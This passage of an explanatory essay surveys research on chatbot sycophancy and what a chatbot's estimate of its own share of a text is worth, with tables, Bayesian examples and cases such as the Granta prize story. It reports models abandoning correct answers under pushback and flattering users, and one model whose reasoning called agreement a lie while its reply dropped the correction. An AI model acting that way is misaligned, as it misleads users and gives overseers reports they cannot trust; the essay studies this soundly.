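Jittham found lower rates with six models from 2024 and 2025. The models read 200 hotel reviews and judged whether each writer had stayed at the hotel or made the review up. The task resembles self-attribution in that the model has to infer where a text came from by reading it. When the user asked "Are you sure?" and told them to reconsider, the models changed 4–11% of their answers. When the user claimed the opposite, they changed 15.5–34%. Between 13% and 27.5% of all judgements went from right to wrong.

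Jittham's figures are inconsistent. On average, 19.4% of the answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported drop is 6.3. The gap between a neutral question and a contradiction is more believable than the exact rates because other researchers have found it too.

Gupta and colleagues compared objections such as "I think you are wrong" with otherwise identical ones that also proposed an answer. Proposing an answer made the models 14 to 49.5 percentage points more likely to give the answer the user wanted, depending on the model and the test. The models were small, but the difference matters for anyone who asks about authorship, because a user who doubts the model's estimate might propose another ("surely it was more like 5%") or only object ("that seems high").

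Even a false reason can add to the pressure on a model to change its answer. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) showed a model its own right answer alongside a note contradicting it, on questions where advice could have an effect. The note overturned 1.9% of the right answers on its own and 20.5% when it included a false rationale.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models read 240 short stories about everyday conduct and judged whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The researchers then replayed each conversation twice, once with a single line of pushback and once without. They subtracted the rate of changed answers without pushback from the rate with it, to remove changes that would have happened anyway.

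The table gives this difference for four models. In one condition the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and in the other the user mildly disputed the answer without giving an opinion.

| Model | Opposite opinion | Mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
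| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

The models that changed their answers most under one kind of pushback weren't the ones that changed most under the other. Across ten of the models, the two rankings had almost no correlation. Claude Opus 5 didn't change under either. An author therefore can't use a model's reputation for firmness to predict how it will react to a particular objection.

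These were moral questions without an agreed answer, so a change wasn't necessarily a mistake. The results also didn't carry over reliably to arithmetic. GPT-5 mini barely changed its arithmetic answers under pushback, while Haiku 4.5 changed most of them. Predicting how either model would handle a question about authorship would be risky.

Huang and Zhang found that, in nearly all the models, pushback had far more effect when the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by asking each question 21 times and noting how often the model's answers disagreed. An opposing opinion changed the model's answer about 40 percentage points more often when those answers were closely divided than when they were unanimous. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten questions with the most divided answers, compared with 25.5 points overall.

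All these tests used one round of pushback. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a mistaken user who kept objecting, with a new argument each time, for up to 25 turns. Four commercial models answered 100 questions that contained a false assumption. They endorsed the assumption within five turns in 25–51% of the conversations, and within 25 turns in 65–97%. A few of these cases weren't concessions, because the models hadn't given the correct answer to begin with. On 100 questions based on stereotypes, the rates were 0–41% within five turns and 20–62% within 25.

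Few authors would argue with a chatbot about a percentage for 25 turns. But when the reply gave in, the model's recorded reasoning often still contained the right answer. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, this happened in 50–89% of the turns they analysed. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement with the user as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. So even if a chatbot can find the right figure, it may not report it.

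### What the chatbot is able to check

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* that the rate depends above all on how hard the user's claim is to check. They tested eight models with reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a neutral question, and the user then pushed a particular answer for three turns. The table shows how often the models had adopted that answer by the end, excluding conversations in which they endorsed it from the start.

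| What the user pushed | Adopted by the last turn |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to an easily checked fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to an easy logic puzzle | 6.4% |
| An exact value for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a hard logic puzzle | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The easy and hard puzzles used the same clues and differed only in the question. The model could rule out the user's answer with a single clue in an easy puzzle but had to combine at least four in a hard one.

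Most of the concessions on hard puzzles came from models that couldn't solve them. The models adopted the user's answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually got wrong, and in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually got right. Yang and colleagues then let two of the models reason as much as possible before answering. The rates at which these two adopted the user's answer on the hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

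This looks like a problem for the sceptic, because much of what resembles flattery may be a reasonable response to a confident person when the model doesn't know the answer. A model that can check the person's claim usually sticks to its result. But Tang and colleagues found that even a model whose reasoning contains the right answer can give in, at least after many objections from a user who adapts to its replies.

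The two studies also differ on emotional appeals. Yang and colleagues found that emotional wording had no more effect than plain repetition. Tang and colleagues found that models weakened their position in 44.3% of the turns that used an emotional appeal, the highest rate for any tactic. But their simulated user chose its tactic in response to the conversation, so it may have used emotional appeals when the model was already starting to give way. Yang and colleagues' comparison is fairer because their wording was fixed.

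### Why an estimate of authorship is especially exposed

None of these experiments asked a chatbot how much of a text it had written, so applying their results to self-attribution is an inference. Still, there are good reasons to expect an estimate of authorship to change more easily than most factual answers.

A chatbot's share of a text is seldom easy to check in the chat, since even measuring its share of the words requires a careful comparison of the versions. A chatbot that names a figure without counting is like a model that hasn't solved the puzzle, and the author's confident correction may be the best information it has. Running a diff should make the chatbot less likely to change its figure when the author disagrees, much as reasoning made models firmer on the hard puzzles.

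Even with a complete transcript, people may disagree about causal share and idea share. If a chatbot treats the division of credit as the author's decision, the closest comparison may be the personal choices that models endorsed in 77% of conversations.

The low rate for unknowable quantities is evidence against this view. Yang and colleagues think that models resist these claims because their training discourages them from stating exact values that nobody has measured. The same training might stop a chatbot from confirming that its share was exactly 5%. But an author can ask a vaguer question, such as "So it's basically mine?", and the chatbot can agree without giving a number.

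A chatbot that answers with a percentage can also give in gradually. In most of the experiments, giving in meant choosing a different answer, so the reversal was obvious. A chatbot that says 30% can move to 25% and then to 20% without contradicting itself outright. A model that hasn't counted probably assigns similar probabilities to neighbouring percentages, so in Yao and colleagues' terms the gap is small and weak pressure can close it. Tang and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 4 to record partial retreats, and a test of self-attribution would need a similar scale.

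The different meanings of "share" make it even easier for the chatbot to back down. In the ten-sentence example, the chatbot's share is 30% if counted by words and 10% if counted by claims. If an author objects to the first figure, the chatbot can switch to the second. Both are correct, so the chatbot and the author may both fail to notice that the new figure answers a different question.

The author also has a personal stake and often reveals it by asking something like "this is still my work, isn't it?" Yao and colleagues found that even base models defer to such claims, especially from a credible source, and an author is a very credible source on the history of their own draft. Some deference is sensible because the author knows who wrote the draft they pasted in, but they have no advantage over the transcript in showing which words the chatbot then added.

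Finally, it is polite for an assistant to be modest about its share. People who help a friend with an essay often say the friend did all the real work, and a model trained on human writing has probably learned this convention. A chatbot also loses nothing by giving up credit, whereas a person may lose a fee or a line on a CV.

Bai and colleagues' tests of self-recognition only partly support this view, because some models almost never claimed a text while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half. Nobody in those tests had asked for credit or hoped for a particular answer, so a chatbot can have a strong bias about authorship that doesn't come from the wishes of the person asking.

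Even a chatbot that does not change its estimate may leave an author with the wrong impression. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined how seven models responded when users stated something false while asking for search terms or reading suggestions. In 29.4% of replies, the models mixed disagreement with praise or confirmation, and these mixed replies usually began with the agreeable part. In an experiment with 300 people, such replies sometimes failed to correct participants' beliefs. An author who reads "the ideas and the voice are entirely yours, though I did introduce about 30% of the wording" may remember only the first half.

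### A test that is still missing

No published test appears to compare the shares chatbots attribute to themselves with logged shares, before and after pushback. The sceptic's case about authorship therefore rests on experiments about facts, puzzles, moral judgements and praise, and on anecdotes such as Raei's. His conversation can't settle the matter, because Claude would have given up the disputed item whether he was right about it or Claude was merely agreeing with him.

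Such a test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could take conversations where they knew the chatbot's word share from saved versions and ask it for an estimate. They could then replay each conversation with "that seems too high", with "that seems too low", and with the line of pushback deleted, as in Huang and Zhang's method. The pushback should contain no new information, and the question should specify word share so that the chatbot couldn't switch to another definition.

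Suppose the logged share is 30%, and the chatbot answers 20% without pushback, 12% after "too high" and 28% after "too low". It has two biases. Its first estimate is 10 points too low, which may be modesty or poor counting, and the estimate then moves 8 points in whichever direction the user pushes. A chatbot that answers 20% regardless of pushback has only the first bias, and an author could correct for that bias if it were consistent across texts.

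The researchers should also vary who is asking. They could pair the same transcript with a question from an author who hopes to have done the work alone or from a teacher who suspects otherwise. If the sceptic is right, the model will give the teacher a higher estimate of its share even if neither of them pushes back.

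## When a changed answer is a correction and when it is a concession

A chatbot that changes its estimate after an objection may be correcting an error. Suppose it estimates without counting that its share of the ten-sentence text is 60%, and the author replies, "You reworded five sentences and added one. The rest was in my draft." If the draft is in the context window, the chatbot can compare the versions, find that it introduced 60 of the 200 words, and change its answer to 30%. This is a correction even though the author wanted a lower figure, because 30% is accurate.

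Even an objection as short as "you only fixed the commas" contains a claim, which the chatbot can check if both versions of the text are in its context window. If it has only the final text, it can reasonably lower its estimate, but the new figure is based only on the author's word.

So sycophancy can't explain every change, and a chatbot that never changed its answer would keep all its mistakes.

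### Room to work out the answer

An objection with no information in it can still help, because it gives the model another chance to think. *Room to Reconsider* measured how often this happens with four small open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and the user then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Each model could write a reply of limited length before giving its final answer.

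The table shows results for two of the models on general exam questions (MMLU) and school science questions (ARC).

| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
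| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Longer replies led to far more corrections, while the rate at which the model gave up correct answers changed much less. An experiment that cuts replies short can therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it is.

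Whether an objection helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the fraction of first answers that were right, c the fraction of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the fraction of right answers that it gives up, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is less than c/(c + k), the break-even point. For Qwen3-4B on the exam questions, the break-even point was 76% with long replies and 59% with short ones. The model had answered 66% correctly, so the objection helped with long replies but not with short ones.

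By this rule, objecting makes more sense after a guess than after a count. Suppose a chatbot guesses its share of the words and is within five percentage points of the true figure 20% of the time. If an objection leads it to correct 40% of its bad estimates and spoil 10% of its good ones, the share of good estimates rises to 50%. If the chatbot had instead run a diff and was right 95% of the time, the same objection would lower that share to 87.5%.

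Long replies didn't eliminate concessions. Qwen3-4B still gave up 11.3% of the right answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%. Suppressing concessions directly can also reduce corrections. When the experimenter adjusted Qwen3-4B's activations until it stopped giving up right answers, its correction rate fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. In that test, however, the model had to answer without reasoning first.

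The tone of a reply is a poor guide to whether the model changed its answer. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, opened 80% of its long replies on the exam questions by conceding to the user, but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. An author who gets an apology should check whether the model's estimate has changed too.

### When there is nothing to work out

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, got a much worse result from an equally empty objection. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions in a few words, and the user then told it that the answer was wrong without suggesting another. The model gave up 71 of its right answers (60%) and corrected 12 of its wrong ones (15%), so its accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. Those two rates put the break-even point at only 20%.

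The short replies may explain the lack of corrections, since Qwen3-4B also corrected only 12% of its wrong exam answers when limited to 96 tokens. They don't explain why Tran's model lost so many right answers, because Qwen3-4B lost only 8% under that limit. The task probably matters too, because a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, and a model can often reason its way to it. A model that doesn't know a trivia answer may have nothing to reason from. But the models were also different, so these two studies can't show how much each factor contributed.

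Tran then looked at the 81 questions that the model got wrong twice. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two, and asking in a fresh conversation corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording.

In another test with four models, Tran inserted one sentence from a reference document. The models corrected 90 of 111 persistent errors when the sentence contained the answer, and 20 of 330 when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also overturned up to 70% of right answers in one test.

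An estimate of word share can resemble either task. If the drafts are in the context window, "that seems too high" may prompt the chatbot to count properly. If it has only the final text, the objection can make it change its guess but gives it no way to reach a better one. Adding the original draft would supply the missing evidence, like inserting the sentence that contains the answer, but a description of how hard the author worked would not.

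### When the objection names a figure

Authors often propose a figure themselves, as in "surely it was more like 10%". In Tran's experiment, merely stating the right answer corrected 57 of the model's 81 wrong answers, and stating a plausible wrong answer led it to abandon 77 of its 119 right ones. The model followed true and false suggestions at similar rates, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the user was right.

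Some models are more selective than others about when they adopt a user's answer. In the audit by Gupta and colleagues, Qwen3-4B switched to the user's answer 42.4% of the time when the user was right and the model had been wrong, but only 1.0% of the time when the user was wrong and the model had been right. Qwen2.5-3B's rates were 77.8% and 43.5%. Gupta and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates separately, because a combined rate of changed answers would count Qwen3-4B's corrections as sycophancy.

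Their audit also shows how easily a test's design can change its result. The benchmark SycEval had reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers than when the user objects afterwards (61.75% against 56.52% on maths problems). But in the two mildest versions of the objection, only the early objection named an answer. When Gupta and colleagues made both objections name an answer, the result reversed in three of five comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, followed the user 33.1 percentage points less often when the objection came first.

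The other problem was where the researchers put the instruction that tells a model how to format its reply. On the same multiple-choice questions, moving this instruction from the objection to the original question made Qwen2.5-3B give up right answers 19 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The result for Qwen2.5-3B depended partly on which questions the researchers counted, but the difference between the models was statistically significant.

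An author can create a similar problem by adding "just give me the number" to an objection. Llama-3.1-8B changed 80.1% of its right answers when the user's objection told it to reply with a single letter, compared with 59.5% without that instruction. A chatbot that may reply only with a number cannot compare drafts in its reply.

### Criticism and the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested how much weight models give to advice. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy. The researchers sometimes left the first model's answer visible to it and sometimes replaced the answer with "xx".

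In the main tests, Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing its first answer made the model less likely to change it, although visible answers were no more likely to be right than hidden ones.

The researchers compared the model with an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule. If p is the confidence in the first answer and q the adviser's accuracy, contradictory advice should change the confidence to

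p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If an ideal observer is 80% confident in an answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence falls to 63% and it keeps the answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, it reacted to contradictory advice 2.58 times as strongly as the ideal observer, on average. In this example, that would lower its confidence to about 37% and make it switch. Its reaction to advice that agreed with it was close to ideal.

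The clearest concessions came when the adviser was right only 50% of the time. With two options, that is no better than chance, so the ideal observer would ignore the advice. Gemma still usually switched answers if its confidence was below about 77% and its first answer was hidden.

The model usually corrected an obvious mistake, even when the mistake was shown as its own first answer. In an easier task, the model had to identify the even number in a pair, and the researchers sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had replaced it, compared with 8.8% when the answer was its own.

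Once a chatbot has named a percentage, that figure may make it less likely to change its answer, but the chatbot may also give too much weight to the author's criticism. Asking again in the same conversation therefore isn't an independent check.

### Pressing in both directions

If an author presses a chatbot only for a lower figure and gets one, the author can't tell whether the first figure was too high or the chatbot gave in. Pressing for a higher figure too helps to show which happened.

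Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, used this idea to measure sycophancy on questions with no agreed answer. They asked six models each question with a hint towards one answer and again with a hint away from it. The score compares how often the models gave that answer:

S = log₁₀ [P(answer | hint towards it) / P(answer | hint away from it)]

The formula also includes a tiny constant so that it never divides by zero. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time after a hint towards "yes" and 30% after a hint away from it, the ratio is 2 and the score is 0.3. A score of zero means the direction of the hint made no difference, and a negative score means the model tended to move away from the answer the user hinted at.

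Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35 when choosing the better of two replies, a ratio of about 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 on moral judgements, a ratio of about 1.3.

The method doesn't require knowing the right answer, so an author can adapt it. The author opens three new conversations with memory and chat search off, then supplies the same drafts and asks the same question in each. After the first estimate, the author replies "That seems too high" in one conversation, "That seems too low" in another and "Please check your answer" in the third. These replies should contain no reason or figure, and the chatbot should have room to answer in full.

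The invented results below show what different patterns could mean.

| First estimate | After "too high" | After "too low" | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 60% | The estimate follows the pressure |
| 30% | 29% | 31% | The estimate is stable |
| 30% | 12% | 30% | The chatbot gives up credit more readily than it claims it |
| 10% | 30% | 30% | The first estimate was a guess, and both objections prompted a recount |

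Suppose a chatbot lowers its estimate from 30% to 10% when a user calls it too high, but raises it from 30% to 60% in a separate conversation when the user calls it too low. The drafts are the same in both conversations, so the chatbot is conceding to pressure. A user who had pressed only for a lower share might have accepted 10% as a correction. If the chatbot instead moves from 10% to 30% in both conversations, the change looks much more like a correction, because it raised its figure even when the user called it too high.

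Estimates also vary by chance. If the chatbot's answers range from 20% to 40% without pressure, a ten-point difference between the two answers given under pressure means little. Repeating each version about five times would show how much the answers vary, and the conversations with the neutral request would show how much of the change comes from asking again.

Staying near 30% under both kinds of pressure doesn't prove that 30% is accurate. The chatbot may have made the same counting mistake each time, or it may be repeating the figure because it is already in the conversation. Its estimate may also hold under one wording and change under another. And if the supplied "draft" already contained some of the chatbot's sentences, every comparison with it will leave them out of the chatbot's share.

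Raei could have replayed his conversation with Claude up to the disputed item and argued that Claude deserved more credit. If Claude had agreed with that too, its withdrawal would be poor evidence that he was right.

### Small changes in wording

Pressure can also come from how a question is worded. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions as statements, beliefs and convictions. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all the versions, and two LLM judges scored the replies for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement. Scores were close to zero for questions and about 24 percentage points higher for the other forms. They rose as the user sounded more certain and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

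This suggests that asking "How many of these words did you introduce?" is safer than saying "I'm convinced I wrote nearly all of this." But sounding certain doesn't always make a model more agreeable. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" replies.

On average, models agreed 48% of the time when asked a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 41% when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% when asked "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with the tentative "maybe?" than with the confident "right?"

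The effect of "right?" also depended on the model's age. Compared with the neutral question, it raised agreement by seven percentage points in Claude 3 Haiku and lowered it by 39 in the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effect shifted the same way in GPT models, from four points more agreement to 28 points less, but not in DeepSeek's models.

Users' wishes could still sway the newer models. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. For GPT-5.6 Luna, this wording raised agreement by 48 points, while "right?" lowered it by 28.

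Parikh's questions were about personal choices, so the percentages may not apply to authorship. Still, a newer chatbot might disagree with "This is mostly mine, right?" but agree with "Mostly mine, maybe?" or when the question follows "I wrote this myself." An author can't safely correct for this by sounding more confident or more hesitant.

The wording of a neutral question can affect how often a model agrees. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed 24% of the time when asked "Is Luna the better choice?" and 59% when asked "Should I go with Luna?", but only 2% when the prompt included both possible cat names. Anyone who compares a neutral estimate with one given under pressure should therefore keep the rest of the wording the same.

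### A better way to ask

The most direct way to keep an author's hopes from influencing a chatbot's estimate is not to mention them. Telling the chatbot to ignore them may not work. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested a similar instruction with information about race and gender in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They compared a model's decisions about people with its decisions on the same cases without that information. GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 3.85 on a log-odds scale. Telling the model to ignore the information increased the difference to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing increased it to 9.24.

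Adding a redacted version to the same conversation didn't solve the problem either. Giving the redacted case to a fresh copy of the model worked, because that copy had never seen the removed details. Showing a model its uninformed copy's answer also made it much less sycophantic towards users who had stated an opinion.

An author can remove a reason for flattery, and perhaps one for modesty, by starting a new conversation and calling the two parties "the writer" and "the editor", without revealing that the user is one and the chatbot may be the other. If the estimate requires the transcript, the author should replace the names there too and delete remarks such as "I really want this to be my own work", but keep the instructions about the text, because causal share depends on them.

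The writer should specify the kind of share in the question, so that the chatbot can't easily switch to another kind when the writer objects. For word share, the writer can ask which words in the edited version weren't in the draft. For causal share, they can ask which changes they didn't request, and for idea share, which claims appear in neither the draft nor their messages.

It also helps to ask for passages before percentages, for example:

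"Compare the draft with the edited version. Quote every passage the editor added or changed, count the new words, and calculate their share of the edited version."

The chatbot then has to do some of the work before it gives a figure, and the author can check the quotations. Both versions should be in the conversation in full, preferably as files if the chatbot can run a diff.

Asking the chatbot how sure it is adds little. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer better than whether the answer is right. In Tran's trivia test, a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

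Telling a model not to be sycophantic is also unreliable. This instruction reduced sycophancy in Dubois and colleagues' experiment, but turning the user's statement into a question worked better, especially when a separate model did the rewriting. In Bhalla and Gligorić's tests, the instruction made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

A more successful procedure made the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. For hints that sounded certain, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 1.40 to 0.02, or from a ratio of about 25 to nearly 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence under the same procedure, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the user, overcorrected. The procedure also included ten worked examples, so a single extra sentence in an author's prompt may have less effect.

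If the author still thinks the figure is wrong, the most useful objection points to a passage, such as "the fourth sentence was already in my draft". The author can then check the new answer against the draft.

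## What a chatbot's estimate is worth in a dispute about authorship

An author who carefully asks a chatbot how much of a text it wrote may be satisfied with the answer. But an editor or teacher who sees the answer later usually wasn't there when the author asked, and may doubt the author as much as the chatbot.

Suppose an author claims that a chatbot wrote less than a fifth of an article, and cites the chatbot's statement that "my part was small" as evidence. The chatbot might produce the same statement even if the author's claim were false, so the statement's value as evidence depends on how often that would happen.

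### How much one answer should change a reader's mind

A *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(answer | claim is true) / P(answer | claim is false)

If a chatbot says "my part was small" 90% of the time when that is true and 70% of the time when it is false, it is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, times as likely to say so when the claim is true. An editor can multiply the odds they gave the claim beforehand by this ratio. If they thought the claim was as likely to be true as false, the odds rise from 1:1 to 1.3:1, a probability of 56%.

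Counting authors gives the same result. Of 100 authors with true claims, 90 get the favourable answer, and so do 70 of 100 with false claims. So 90 of the 160 favourable answers (56%) go to authors with true claims.

An editor who started at 20% would end up at 24%, and one who started at 90% would end up at 92%, and few decisions would depend on such a small change.

The table compares three invented chatbots, for an editor who starts at 50%.

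| Chatbot | Says "small" when true | Says "small" when false | Likelihood ratio | Editor ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest with everyone | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Modest with most people | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 56% |
| Compares complete drafts | 90% | 5% | 18 | 95% |

All three give the right answer to 90% of authors whose claims are true, so a test on only those authors couldn't distinguish them.

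If a chatbot usually flatters people, its unfavourable answers are stronger evidence than its favourable ones. The second chatbot in the table gives an unfavourable answer, meaning it doesn't call its part small, for 10% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Such an answer is a third as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, so it lowers a 50% probability that the claim is true to 25%. However, an author has little reason to pass that answer on.

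Without a published test of self-attribution, an editor can't look up the ratio. An estimate of it based on articles with known histories would apply only to the chatbot tested, the question asked and the material the chatbot was given.

### When the author chooses which answer to show

Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, and asking again takes almost no effort. Suppose a better chatbot gives the favourable answer 90% of the time when it is true and 30% when it is false. A single favourable answer then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that it is true from 50% to 75%.

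Now suppose the author asks in five new conversations and shows the editor only the most favourable answer. If the five answers are independent, the probability that a false claim gets at least one favourable answer is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

An author with a false claim has about an 83% chance of getting at least one favourable answer in five attempts, and an author with a true claim is almost certain to get one. A favourable answer is therefore only about 1.2 times (1/0.83) as likely when the claim is true, so an editor who knows about the five attempts should raise the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 55%. An editor who thinks the author asked once will raise it to 75%.

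The author may not mean to deceive anyone. They might ask again because the first figure looked wrong, or try a different chatbot for a second opinion, and stop when an answer seems sensible, which will often be the one they expected.

The 83% is too high if the chatbot makes the same mistake in every conversation. It may be too low if the author also rewords the question or argues with the answers.

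To discount the selection, an editor would need to know how many times the author asked and see every answer. With the same invented rates, four favourable answers out of five have a ratio of about 12. Three out of five have a ratio of

(0.9³ × 0.1²) / (0.3³ × 0.7²) ≈ 0.55

which counts against the author, because a true claim would usually get four or five. An author who shows all three favourable answers and hides the other two would leave the opposite impression. These ratios also assume independent answers, so an editor shouldn't take the large ones at face value.

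The editor would also need the full conversations, with the files the author supplied and any saved instructions or memories that could have influenced the reply. It may be easier for the editor to get the versions of the text from the author and ask the chatbot themselves. The editor would then know how many times they had asked and could press for both a higher and a lower figure, but would still have to trust that the first version is the author's own.

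### ChatGPT and the students in Texas

An accuser can also ask a chatbot whether it wrote a text. In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce told his students that he had pasted their assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. Some students received a temporary grade of incomplete. The university said that nobody failed the course or missed graduation as a result, and several students cleared their names.

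Suppose an instructor asks ChatGPT whether it wrote each of 40 students' essays. It wrote 4 of them, but it answers "yes" to half of all the essays it sees, regardless of who wrote them. It will answer "yes" for about 20 essays, about two of which it wrote. That is 10%, the same proportion as in the whole class, so the answers don't help the instructor identify the students who used ChatGPT.

Even a chatbot that rarely claims human writing as its own can lead to false accusations if someone asks it about enough people. If it wrongly claims 10% of human essays, there is a 96% chance that it will claim at least one essay from a class of 30 honest students.

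OpenAI released a separate detector for AI-written text in January 2023 and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy, according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). Business Today's *OpenAI warns teachers that ChatGPT cannot detect AI-generated content* (2023) reported that by September, OpenAI was also telling teachers that ChatGPT had no "knowledge" of which content could be AI-generated.

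OpenAI has softened the warning on one of its help pages. In the older version, *Can I ask ChatGPT if it wrote something?*, OpenAI described ChatGPT's answers as random, with no basis in fact. It now says only that they "are not reliable evidence of authorship".

The difference affects the likelihood ratio. If the answers are strictly random, a given answer is equally likely whether or not ChatGPT wrote the text, and the ratio is exactly 1. An unreliable answer could have a ratio somewhat above 1. The newer wording fits the tests of self-recognition better, since some models could pick out their own text more often than chance, at least under favourable conditions. But OpenAI gives no error rate, so a teacher cannot know how much weight to give an answer.

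Teachers can't easily solve the problem by switching to a detector. OpenAI's *How can educators respond to students presenting AI-generated content as their own?* says that the company's own detector labelled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. OpenAI also saw signs that such tools could disproportionately affect students who had learned English as a second language, or whose writing was particularly formulaic or concise. Those observations concern OpenAI's detector, and newer ones have done much better in tests.

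### Claude's verdict on a prize story

A chatbot's opinion became part of a much more public dispute in May 2026. The literary magazine Granta had just published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize on its website, and readers suspected that AI had written one of the stories, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. They pointed to its odd similes and its "it's not X, it's Y" constructions. Futurism reported that the detector Pangram had flagged the story as 100% AI-generated.

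Granta's publisher then said in a statement that Granta had shown Claude the story and asked whether it was AI-generated (Rausing, 2026). Claude concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human".

The end of the reply was more cautious. Claude wrote that a few passages, including a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, were specific in a way that models rarely produce unprompted. It suggested that if the story had a human core, it was in these passages, and AI had elaborated around them. Rausing thought that perhaps nobody would ever know, and that a chatbot's criticism of these writers might reflect its own bias.

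The phrase "not produced unaided by a human" is ambiguous. It can mean that a human helped an AI write the text, or that a person wrote it with AI's help. KBC's *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI* followed the quotation with a reminder that all generative AI needs human prompts. On the first reading, then, the phrase is true of everything a chatbot has written. The end of Claude's reply makes it fairly clear that Claude meant the second.

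But "unaided" doesn't specify how much help or what kind. The verdict fits both a story in which a chatbot replaced three adjectives and one that a chatbot wrote from a single line. Rausing had asked whether the story was AI-generated, and a reader could easily take "almost certainly" as a yes.

Nazir denied using AI. According to The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026), he told The Observer that a chronic health condition makes long sessions at a desk difficult, so he dictates almost everything to his phone, then edits it lightly with a keyboard. A writer who dictates has software help with every sentence, so Claude's verdict and Nazir's denial could, strictly speaking, both be true.

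The verdict would be hard to use as evidence even with clearer wording. An editor would need to know how often Claude gives the same verdict on stories that people wrote without AI, and Rausing didn't report a comparison. Granta had published the prize's winners for more than ten years, so it could have given Claude some from before ChatGPT existed and counted the wrong verdicts. A Pangram researcher said the company had found no AI in winning entries from earlier years. This gives the detector's result some support that Claude's lacks, though Pangram sells the detector.

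Claude's opinion may not have been independent of the accusations either. Rausing didn't say whether Claude could search the web, where readers were already calling the story machine-written. If it found their posts, its verdict partly repeated their suspicion.

The exact question also matters, and Rausing only summarised hers. In *Defending authors with words that aren’t their own*, a blogger describes asking Claude to point out traces of AI writing in a text that French authors' societies had sent to their members. The blogger added that "it is quite clear that it was written by an artificial intelligence". That may well have been right, but a chatbot can find a few suspicious phrases in almost any polished text. Given such a request, it would be almost as likely to list some if a person had written the text.

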